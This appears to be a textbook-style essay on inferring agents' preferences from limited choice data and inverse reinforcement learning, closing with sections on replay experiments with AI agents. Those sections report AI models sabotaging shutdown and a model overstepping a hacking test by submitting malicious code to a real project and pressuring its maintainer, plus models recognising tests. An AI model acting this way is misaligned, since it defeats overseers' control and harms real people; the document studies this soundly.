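The results of Masatlioglu and colleagues require a choice from every possible menu. Ten options produce 1,013 menus of two or more, so hardly any real record is complete. In *Bounded rationality and limited data sets*, de Clippel and Rozen (2021) found that earlier researchers had tested partial records by checking a theory's conditions only on the recorded menus. This works for ordinary rationality, as Afriat's theorem illustrates, because a ranking that explains the recorded choices also supplies the missing ones. Other theories don't guarantee that the missing choices can be filled in consistently with the theory.

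A simple theory might require only that the agent never takes a dessert when a better one is on the menu, without requiring that the desserts can be ranked from best to worst. Someone who takes pie over brownies, brownies over doughnuts and doughnuts over pie satisfies this theory if the record contains only those pairs. But if all three desserts were on the menu, each would be worse than one of the others, so the agent couldn't take any of them without violating the theory.

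The same problem affects tests of limited attention. Samir's canteen also serves eclairs and flan, and the observer has recorded six of his choices. This is de Clippel and Rozen's example, with desserts in place of letters.

| Day | Menu | Samir takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | pie, eclair | eclair |
| 2 | eclair, flan | flan |
| 3 | pie, brownie, doughnut | doughnut |
| 4 | pie, doughnut, eclair | pie |
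| 5 | brownie, doughnut, eclair | brownie |
| 6 | brownie, eclair, flan | eclair |

If we check only these menus, limited attention seems to fit. Suppose Samir ranks the desserts in the order pie, doughnut, eclair, brownie, flan, and each day notices only the dessert he takes and those he likes less. The attention condition applies only to two pairs of days: 4 and 1, which differ by the doughnut, and 6 and 2, which differ by the brownie. He noticed the extra dessert both times, so his choices don't violate the condition.

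But consider what he would take if there were only brownies and doughnuts:

1. Without the doughnut, his choice changes from pie on day 4 to an eclair on day 1. So he prefers pie to doughnuts.
2. On day 3 he took a doughnut although there was pie, so he didn't notice the pie. Without it he would notice the same desserts and take a doughnut again.
3. Without the brownie, his choice changes from an eclair on day 6 to flan on day 2. So he prefers eclairs to brownies.
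4. On day 5 he took a brownie although there was an eclair, so he didn't notice the eclair. Without it he would take a brownie again.

Steps 2 and 4 are about the same menu of brownies and doughnuts, and he can't take both. No agent with limited attention could have produced this record, even though every recorded choice seems to fit.

De Clippel and Rozen found similar false positives for shortlisting, in which an agent rules out some options by one criterion and then chooses among the rest by another.

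### The correct test

De Clippel and Rozen call a record consistent with a theory if some complete set of choices, one for every menu, obeys the theory and agrees with the record. Samir's record leaves out 20 of the 26 possible menus, but the observer can test its consistency just by comparing the recorded menus in pairs, without filling in the missing choices one by one.

Suppose an agent takes x from menu S and y from menu T, and both options are on both menus. Then at least one of these must be true:

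- it prefers x to something that is only on S;
- it prefers y to something that is only on T.

Otherwise the agent noticed none of the options that were on only one of the two menus, S and T. Removing those options would not have changed what it noticed, so it would have noticed the same things on both menus as on the menu of options they share, and made the same choice from both. De Clippel and Rozen prove that a record is consistent with limited attention if and only if some ranking meets all these requirements.

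Samir's record fails because of three of them:

| Days compared | What Samir must prefer |
| --- | --- |
| 1 and 4 | pie to doughnuts |
| 2 and 6 | eclairs to brownies |
| 3 and 5 | doughnuts to pie, or brownies to eclairs |

The "or" in the last row makes larger records hard to test. De Clippel and Rozen prove that testing for limited attention is NP-hard, so probably no method is quick for every record.

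Some records are still easy to test, such as those where every requirement is that a particular option beats at least one of several others. The observer can build the ranking from the bottom. They find an option with no unmet requirements, put it in the lowest open place, cross out the requirements this satisfies, and repeat. If every remaining option still has an unmet requirement, no ranking works.

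The requirements take this simpler form if, whenever two menus produce an "or", the record also includes the menu containing only the options they share. For days 3 and 5, that menu has only brownies and doughnuts. If Samir took a doughnut from it, this choice and the one on day 5 would together require him to prefer brownies to eclairs. If he took a brownie, this choice and the one on day 3 would require him to prefer doughnuts to pie. Either requirement would contradict something we already know, so one more lunch would have exposed the problem even to an observer using the wrong test.

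Choice overload can be tested on a partial record with the same comparisons that would test it on a complete one. How much missing menus hinder a test therefore depends on the theory as well as the record.

### Predicting choices from unrecorded menus

An earlier version of *Bounded Rationality and Limited Datasets* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2020) also explains what an observer can predict. An option is a possible choice from an unrecorded menu if adding that choice to the record would leave the record consistent with the theory. Nittka and Booth tested conjectures about beliefs in much the same way, by adding them to the record.

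Suppose the observer has only days 1, 3 and 4 of Samir's record and wants to know whether he would take a brownie or a doughnut. Taking the brownie, together with his choice on day 3, would imply that he prefers doughnuts to pie, but days 1 and 4 imply the opposite. Taking the doughnut is consistent with the record. The observer can therefore infer that Samir will take the doughnut, despite knowing little about his ranking and even though Samir doesn't notice everything.

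From day 3 alone, we couldn't rule out a brownie. He might have noticed the pie that day and liked it less than the doughnut, and without the pie he might have looked at different desserts. The other two days show that he didn't notice the pie.

No choice from any missing menu would make the full six-day record consistent, so an observer who relied on the wrong test would accept a theory that gives no prediction for Samir's next lunch.

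### How much limited attention can explain

Akgün and Gerasimou tested these theories on two experiments in which members of an online knitting community chose garments. In the first, 277 people chose from all 11 menus that can be made from a set of four dresses. In the second, 336 people chose from 16 of the 26 menus that can be made from a set of five ponchos, leaving out the menus of three. For 70% of people in the first experiment and 50% in the second, a single ranking of the garments explained all of the person's choices. For each theory, the table shows how many of the remaining people it explained, and how many it explained of 10,000 simulated people who chose at random.

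| Theory | Dresses: people | Dresses: random choices | Ponchos: people | Ponchos: random choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited attention | 91% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Choice overload | 62% | 35% | 62% | 21% |
| Shortlisting | 5% | 1% | 10% | 0.3% |

The limited-attention model fits the poncho choices perfectly, but it fits random choices just as well, so this is no evidence for the model. Akgün and Gerasimou suggest that the missing three-poncho menus leave too much freedom in assuming what people noticed.

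That seems right, but the test is also too lenient. Their program applies the attention condition only to recorded menus, as the earlier researchers had done. Call the ponchos A to E, and suppose somebody makes these choices:

- She takes D from all five, but C when A is missing. So she prefers D to A.
- She takes A from A, B, D and E, but E from A and E. So she prefers A to B or D.
- She takes B from A, B, C and D, but C from B and C. So she prefers B to A or D.

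Each of A, B and D now has to be better than at least one of the other two, which is impossible for the worst of the three. De Clippel and Rozen's test therefore rejects these choices. The program accepts them because getting from four ponchos to two takes two removals, and the menu in between isn't in the record. The correct test would give a more reliable figure for the ponchos. The dress results don't have this problem because that record is complete.

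Limited attention also allows many explanations when it does fit a person's choices. In the dress experiment, an average of 1,932 combinations of ranking and attention fitted each person it could explain. Akgün and Gerasimou reduced these to about eight by keeping, for each ranking, only the explanations in which the person notices as much as possible. When they instead assumed that people maximised one ranking but made occasional mistakes, usually a single ranking fitted best.

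Complete records of choices among many options would test a theory far more strictly. Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022) prove in *Bounded rationality is rare* that, for most theories of bounded rationality, the share of possible complete records that the theory can explain approaches zero as the number of options grows. A theory that would be easy to refute with a complete record can therefore still fit almost any short one.

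### Recording what might have caught the agent's attention

Cheung and colleagues assume that the observer can't see which options the agent noticed, but knows how often each one was advertised or displayed. In their model, the agent notices a display with a fixed probability, and the displayed option may then displace others the agent would have considered.

Suppose pie is Priya's favourite, the canteen displays it by the till on 80% of days, and she takes it on 20% of days. She takes pie whenever the display gets her attention, so the display can get her attention on at most a quarter of the days it is there. The observer can calculate this limit without knowing what else she noticed. To show that the display had any effect, Cheung and colleagues need a further assumption about how her attention changes as the menu gets shorter.

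Menus may also depend on the agents' preferences. Suppose one canteen serves both pie and brownies because its customers love brownies, while another serves only pie because its customers don't. Everybody who has the choice takes a brownie, so an observer who pooled the two records might think that everybody prefers brownies. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) uses both how often each menu occurs in different markets and what people choose from it. Under the paper's assumptions, these data are enough to identify people's preferences, so the observer needs to record what each canteen serves even on days when it serves only one dessert.

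## Telling goals apart from limitations

A shopper who never buys crisps may dislike them, or may never visit the aisle where they are. Masatlioglu and colleagues could tell these cases apart only by assuming something about how shoppers notice products, and the models of planning and memory relied on similar assumptions about how agents fail. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) concluded that an observer who makes no such assumption can learn nothing about an agent's goals, even from a perfect record of its behaviour.

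### One behaviour, opposite goals

Kofi plays chess with his niece and loses every time. He may be a good player who wants her to win, or a poor player who wants to win himself.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function R, which represents its goals, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. A policy specifies what the agent would do in every situation. All the agent's skills, biases and mistakes are part of the planner. A planner and a reward function explain the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the agent's actual policy.

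They assume that the observer already knows π. In Kofi's case, this includes what he would do in any position, after any message and for any prize, so the observer would learn nothing more by watching him for longer.

Suppose Kofi makes a single choice between a winning move and a losing one. He may want to win, want his niece to win, or not care. A planner specifies which move he would make given each goal, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners, and 24 combinations of planner and goal. If he plays the losing move, we can rule out half of the combinations, but four planners remain for each goal, so we have learned nothing about which goal he has.

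For a complete policy, the possible explanations include these:

| How Kofi plans | What he wants |
| --- | --- |
| As well as possible | His niece to win |
| As badly as possible | To win himself |
| The same way whatever he wants | Nothing |
| He takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To make exactly the moves he makes |
| He takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To avoid exactly the moves he makes |

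The second row negates both the planner and the reward function in the first. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the behaviour is the same. The fourth row uses the reward function R_π, which is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else. Like the desire to stay put in Dennett's lectern example, this reward function is simply read off the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

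Offering Kofi £100 to win would not separate his goals from his limitations. If he then won, he might be a good planner who cares more about the money than about his niece. Or he might plan as badly as possible, wanting to win but wanting even more to avoid being paid.

This matters to anyone who wants to help Kofi. Suppose an assistant has to decide whether to give him advice on winning, and the right decision is worth 1 to him and the wrong one −1. Either decision could leave him 2 worse off than the alternative, while tossing a coin would leave him 1 worse off on average than the right decision. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, no policy can guarantee losing less than half of the most that could be lost, whatever the reward function.

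### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Some of these explanations seem contrived, so we might hope to exclude them by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

Any program for a planner and a goal can be turned into a program for the behaviour by running the planner on the goal. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Adding a line to that shortest program turns it into a planner that ignores its goal and produces the behaviour. With an empty goal, this planner forms an explanation almost as short as any can be. The explanations in the rows about immediate reward need only a few more lines, and so does changing the two signs.

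We can't tell from a program's length which part of it is the goal. The shortest program for Kofi's behaviour may contain a goal and a way of planning, since a list of all his moves would be far longer. But we can also treat that whole program, goal included, as a planner that ignores whatever goal it is given.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would accept is considerably longer, because it has to include how strong each bias is. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats this as a bias has to state how far each price was from what the person really wanted to pay, which isn't needed just to predict the prices.

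This last step is a conjecture, based on the observations that people disagree about what is rational and that nobody has found a simple rule for separating goals from biases. The other steps are proved, but only for programming languages that can express the basic operations briefly. One could design a language in which the right explanation is a single character, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, as is common in this kind of reasoning, an explanation ten bits longer, which might count as "almost as short", is about a thousand times less likely.

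Even so, simplicity seems unlikely to favour Kofi's real goal over its opposite, because most languages express "choose the largest" and "choose the smallest" equally briefly. This part of the argument would hold even if the conjecture were false.

### What observers assume instead

People judge one another's goals all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, because no one can derive them from observation alone.

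We can rule out the opposite goal by assuming only that Kofi is better than chance at getting what he wants. If his behaviour does better than random moves at achieving some goal, it does worse than random moves at achieving the opposite. The assumption seems hard to deny of anyone who can do everyday tasks such as getting dressed, but it still leaves a great many possible goals.

Knowing about particular biases narrows the choice further. If we consider only that Kofi plays well or that he looks one move ahead, we can tell from his games which is true, because a short-sighted player who wanted to win would still capture an undefended queen. But someone has to decide what counts as a bias. To call the effect of the social security numbers a bias, we have to assume that people don't want to pay prices that match their number. Hardly anyone would dispute this, but it is an assumption about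 what people want.

Shared assumptions don't cover every case either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer.

If we ask Kofi, his answer is more behaviour to explain, because his policy already includes everything he would say. "I let her win" is evidence of his goal only if he knows what he wants and is trying to tell us. People's reports about their own values can also change with the order of the questions.

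Looking inside the agent may help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been betting as if he has that hand, and Alice calls his bet. If she wants the money, she must think her hand is better, and if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she must think his is. Suppose we could read the program that produced her decision. One version calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Alice seems to want the money if she runs the first version, and to want to flatter Bob if she runs the second. But human brains have no labels, and even in a program we would have to be sure that the number labelled "chance of winning" really was her estimate of that chance.

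### What remains unclear when the planner is known

Suppose the observer is right about how the agent plans. Several reward functions usually still fit.

Lena can walk to the library or take a bus that is equally likely to go to the lake or the market. She doesn't find out which until she is on board. If she makes a softmax choice with β = 1 and takes the bus 73% of the time, the bus ride must be worth 1 more to her than the library. If the library is worth 4, the lake and the market are worth 5 on average, but they could be worth 5 each, or 10 and 0, or 0 and 10, and recording more of her trips won't show which.

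The observer also can't detect rewards that always cancel out. Lena might gain 3 by arriving at a place and lose 3 by leaving it, and every trip through it would have the same total as before. In general, if Φ gives any number to each situation, the reward for going from s to s′ by action a can change to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without affecting the agent's behaviour. The discount rate γ is how much of its value a reward keeps if it comes one step later.

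Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses what remains ambiguous under the standard models of behaviour. For softmax choice in a single known environment, these two ambiguities are the only ones. An agent that always takes the best action reveals less, because its choices don't show how much better that action is. If Lena took the bus every day, we would only know that the ride was worth at least as much to her as the library.

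Some ambiguity is harmless, because rewards that cancel out never change which behaviour is best as long as the discount factor γ stays the same. But if the bus starts going only to the lake, it matters a great deal whether the lake is worth 10 or 0.

### What happens when the planner is wrong

An observer is rarely right about exactly how an agent plans. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate look for the precise conditions under which each standard model of planning can be wrong and still lead to sound conclusions about the agent's reward.

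The softmax model can work well even when some of its assumptions about the agent are wrong. It assumes that the agent's most frequent action in each situation is the best one. If that is true, the observer will correctly infer which behaviour is best, even if the other probabilities don't follow a softmax rule. This is why an observer who assumed the wrong β could badly underestimate how much Yusuf preferred coffee machine A but still rank it above B.

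Under any of the standard models, an observer who assumes the wrong discount rate can infer the wrong preferences. Suppose Lena can get a coffee worth 2 to her at a kiosk one minute away, or one worth 3 at a café five minutes away. If her discount factor γ is 0.9 per minute, the kiosk is worth 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and the café 3 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 1.77, so she goes to the kiosk. An observer who thinks she doesn't mind waiting will conclude that she prefers the kiosk's coffee, and will bring her the wrong one if they offer to fetch her a cup.

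The models also fail if the observer is wrong about what the agent expects its actions to do. For example, the café looked like Marta's destination because the observer wrongly assumed she knew the footbridge was closed. A missed message easily causes this error because it affects what the agent expects but nothing the observer can see.

A nearly correct model of an agent's behavior can lead to large errors in the values inferred from it. Suppose Lena takes a taxi once in a million trips, but the observer's data suggest once in a thousand. The two rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but under softmax choice with β = 1, the observer will overestimate the value of the taxi by ln(1000) ≈ 6.9. This error may not matter until Lena's usual options are unavailable, for example when the bus has stopped running and the library has closed.

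### Separating beliefs from preferences in a negotiation

With enough structure, an observer can separate what an agent wants from what it believes. In *Simultaneously Modeling Humans’ Preferences and their Beliefs about Others’ Preferences*, Ficici and Pfeffer (2008) asked why people often make more generous offers than they need to. They may like being generous, or wrongly think the other person would refuse a smaller offer.

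In the model, a proposer makes an offer, and a responder accepts it, refuses it or takes an offer from somebody else. The proposer multiplies how much they would like the deal by how likely they think the responder is to accept, then makes a softmax choice among all possible offers. If offers differ in only one feature x, the expected value of an offer is

EU(x) = wx / (1 + e^(−vx) + e^(z − vx)).

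Here w is how much the proposer values x, v is how much they think the responder values it, and z is how attractive they think the rival offer is.

Two proposers both have v = 1. One has w = 1 and z = 0. The other values x twice as much, with w = 2, but expects stronger competition, with z = 1.74. An offer with x = 1 has an expected value of 0.58 for both, so the observer can't tell them apart. At x = 5, the expected values are 4.9 and 9.6, respectively. The responder is now almost certain to accept, so beliefs about the responder hardly matter and the difference comes from preferences.

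Ficici and Pfeffer's proof uses the same idea. For extreme enough offers, the formula becomes a straight line with slope w, which fixes the preferences. How the value changes over less extreme offers then fixes v and z, so no two settings of these numbers produce the same behaviour for all possible offers. The proof covers a single type of proposer, and different mixtures of types might still produce the same behaviour.

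The model was tested on 69 people, who made 536 offers while trading coloured chips to move across a board. The table shows how well each version predicted offers it had not been trained on. Lower scores are better.

| What the model assumes about proposers | Score |
| --- | --- |
| They may have wrong beliefs about responders | 4.070 |
| They all have the same beliefs | 4.080 |
| They have correct beliefs | 4.087 |
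| They don't think about responders | 4.422 |
| They think responders want what they want | 4.499 |
| They choose at random | 5.011 |

People clearly weren't assuming that others were like themselves. The evidence that their beliefs were wrong is much weaker, since a difference as large as the one between the first and third rows would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Even with a proof that unlimited data would give a single answer, 536 offers may be too few to give one.

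The result also depends on the planner. Ficici and Pfeffer acknowledge that a proposer might make generous offers to avoid risk, a motive their model omits. If we reverse every preference and suppose that the proposer favours the offers with the lowest expected value, the predictions stay the same, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies.

### Choosing the inputs

Most of the observers so far have had to wait for something informative to happen, but an observer who can choose what the agent faces can test the agent directly. For example, the observer could tell one of Booth and Nittka's agents ¬p to find out whether it could ever give up its belief in p.

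In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh studied how observing an agent in different environments helps an observer infer its rewards. They distinguish experimental ambiguity, which comes from the environment, from representational ambiguity, which comes from how we write down rewards. They prove that an observer who can choose the right environments can eliminate all the experimental ambiguity, and that a few environments are enough if the observer can decide what each action leads to.

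Lena's bus shows why so few are needed. Suppose she always takes the best option, and we already know that she likes the lake best and the library least. We give the lake a value of 1 and the library a value of 0. To find the value of the market, we offer her a choice between the market and a taxi that goes to the lake with probability q and otherwise to the library. She will choose the market if it is worth more than q. We start with q at 0.5 and halve the remaining range after each choice. Seven choices are enough to find the value of the market to within 0.01.

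The environments have to differ in the right way. Offering her the original bus a thousand times would reveal nothing new. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Amin, Jiang and Singh, points out that the ambiguity also remains if a person and a machine work together in a single environment, even though the person can help the machine understand what they want.

Some ambiguity remains whatever the observer does. Multiplying all of Lena's rewards by ten, or adding ten to each, would not change her choices. Amin and Singh regard this ambiguity as superficial because it doesn't affect which options she prefers. A more serious problem is that their result assumes the agent behaves optimally. If Lena always took the worst option, the same seven answers would be consistent with the opposite preferences.

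The observer also controls the offer but not what Lena believes about it. If a friend has told her that the taxi driver always goes to the library, she will refuse the taxi however much she likes the lake.

### Replaying a case with clearer instructions

An observer can never repeat an occasion exactly with a person, but they can return a computer program to an earlier point, change one thing in its input, and run it again as often as they like. Researchers have done this with AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as running commands on a computer.

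Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, gave AI agents a set of problems and then started to shut down the computer. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Some readers suspected a drive for self-preservation, but the agents had also been told to do the problems and might have thought that instruction took priority.

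In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this explanation on the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When the team repeated the test with instructions stating that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

The table shows what several explanations predict.

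| Explanation | Original instructions | Shutdown has priority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent misunderstood which instruction came first | resists | complies |
| It wants above all to keep running | resists | resists |
| It wants above all to finish the task | resists | resists |
| It wants to keep running, but puts clear instructions first | resists | complies |

The replay rules out the second and third explanations for Gemini 2.5 Pro in this setting. It can't distinguish a misunderstanding from a weaker wish to keep running that a clear instruction overrides. The model's reasoning suggests a misunderstanding, but to use it as evidence, as with Kofi's answer, we have to assume that it describes the real cause.

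Palisade also tried telling models to allow the shutdown and to prioritize this over "literally any other instruction". According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, this mostly reduced resistance, but xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 97% of runs instead of 93%. Uncertainty about priorities is therefore a poor explanation for Grok 4's resistance. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. It reports that models were, surprisingly, less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt (the standing instructions for a conversation) than when it was in the user's message.

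Removing part of an agent's instructions can be as informative as adding to them. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which sabotage for self-preservation almost vanished once the prompts stopped emphasising the agent's goal. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz reported that agents sabotaged the shutdown of other AI models even when the prompts did not emphasise a goal.

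### Replaying a case with different facts

The shutdown replays changed the agents' instructions, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, changed what an agent had been told about the world.

In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. The task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the test's limits in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In its reasoning, the model described the maintainer as part of the simulation.

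The obvious explanation for Mythos 5's attack is that it falsely believed the maintainer wasn't real. If it attacked only because it had too little evidence that the maintainer was real, more evidence should have stopped it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces the investigation, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

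During long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, replaced misleading terms such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added as many as sixteen pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let the model continue from this edited summary for up to fifty turns, while another program simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the real internet. They ran 25 trials for each number of additions. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the test allowed it.

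With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and against the rules. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all sixteen additions. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs.

A lack of evidence therefore can't explain the attack. The model also can't have been completely set on attacking, since the explicit prohibition usually worked. But we can't conclude that it knew throughout that it was harming someone, because the researchers changed the evidence it saw, which may not have changed what it believed. When they asked about the maintainer after each turn of the runs with all sixteen additions, Mythos 5 answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although nothing it had seen supported this.

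Its arguments for this were often bad. It treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign of a trap, though many programmers use them. In 12% of its answers, it took the year 2026 as evidence that its surroundings were fake. It also argued that the test must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of it, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution.

Järviniemi and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that poor reasoning ability produced these arguments. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of them. And all the clearly invalid arguments led to the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas carelessness should sometimes have led to the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had favoured whatever conclusions let the model complete its task. They had no access to details of the training, so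 its role remains a hypothesis.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and actions was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking tests to see how often they would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. In its reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly described such an attack as harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles. We couldn't tell from their actions alone which model was unwilling to attack and which couldn't see how to.

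Even an agent's reasoning may not be enough to tell its goals from its limitations, because the agent can notice that it is in a test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of the simulated hacking tests that the results of its actions were fabricated, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replays for a similar reason. Newer Anthropic models attacked less than Mythos 5 but also suspected far more often that their conduct was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether these models have become less willing to harm people or better at recognising a test.
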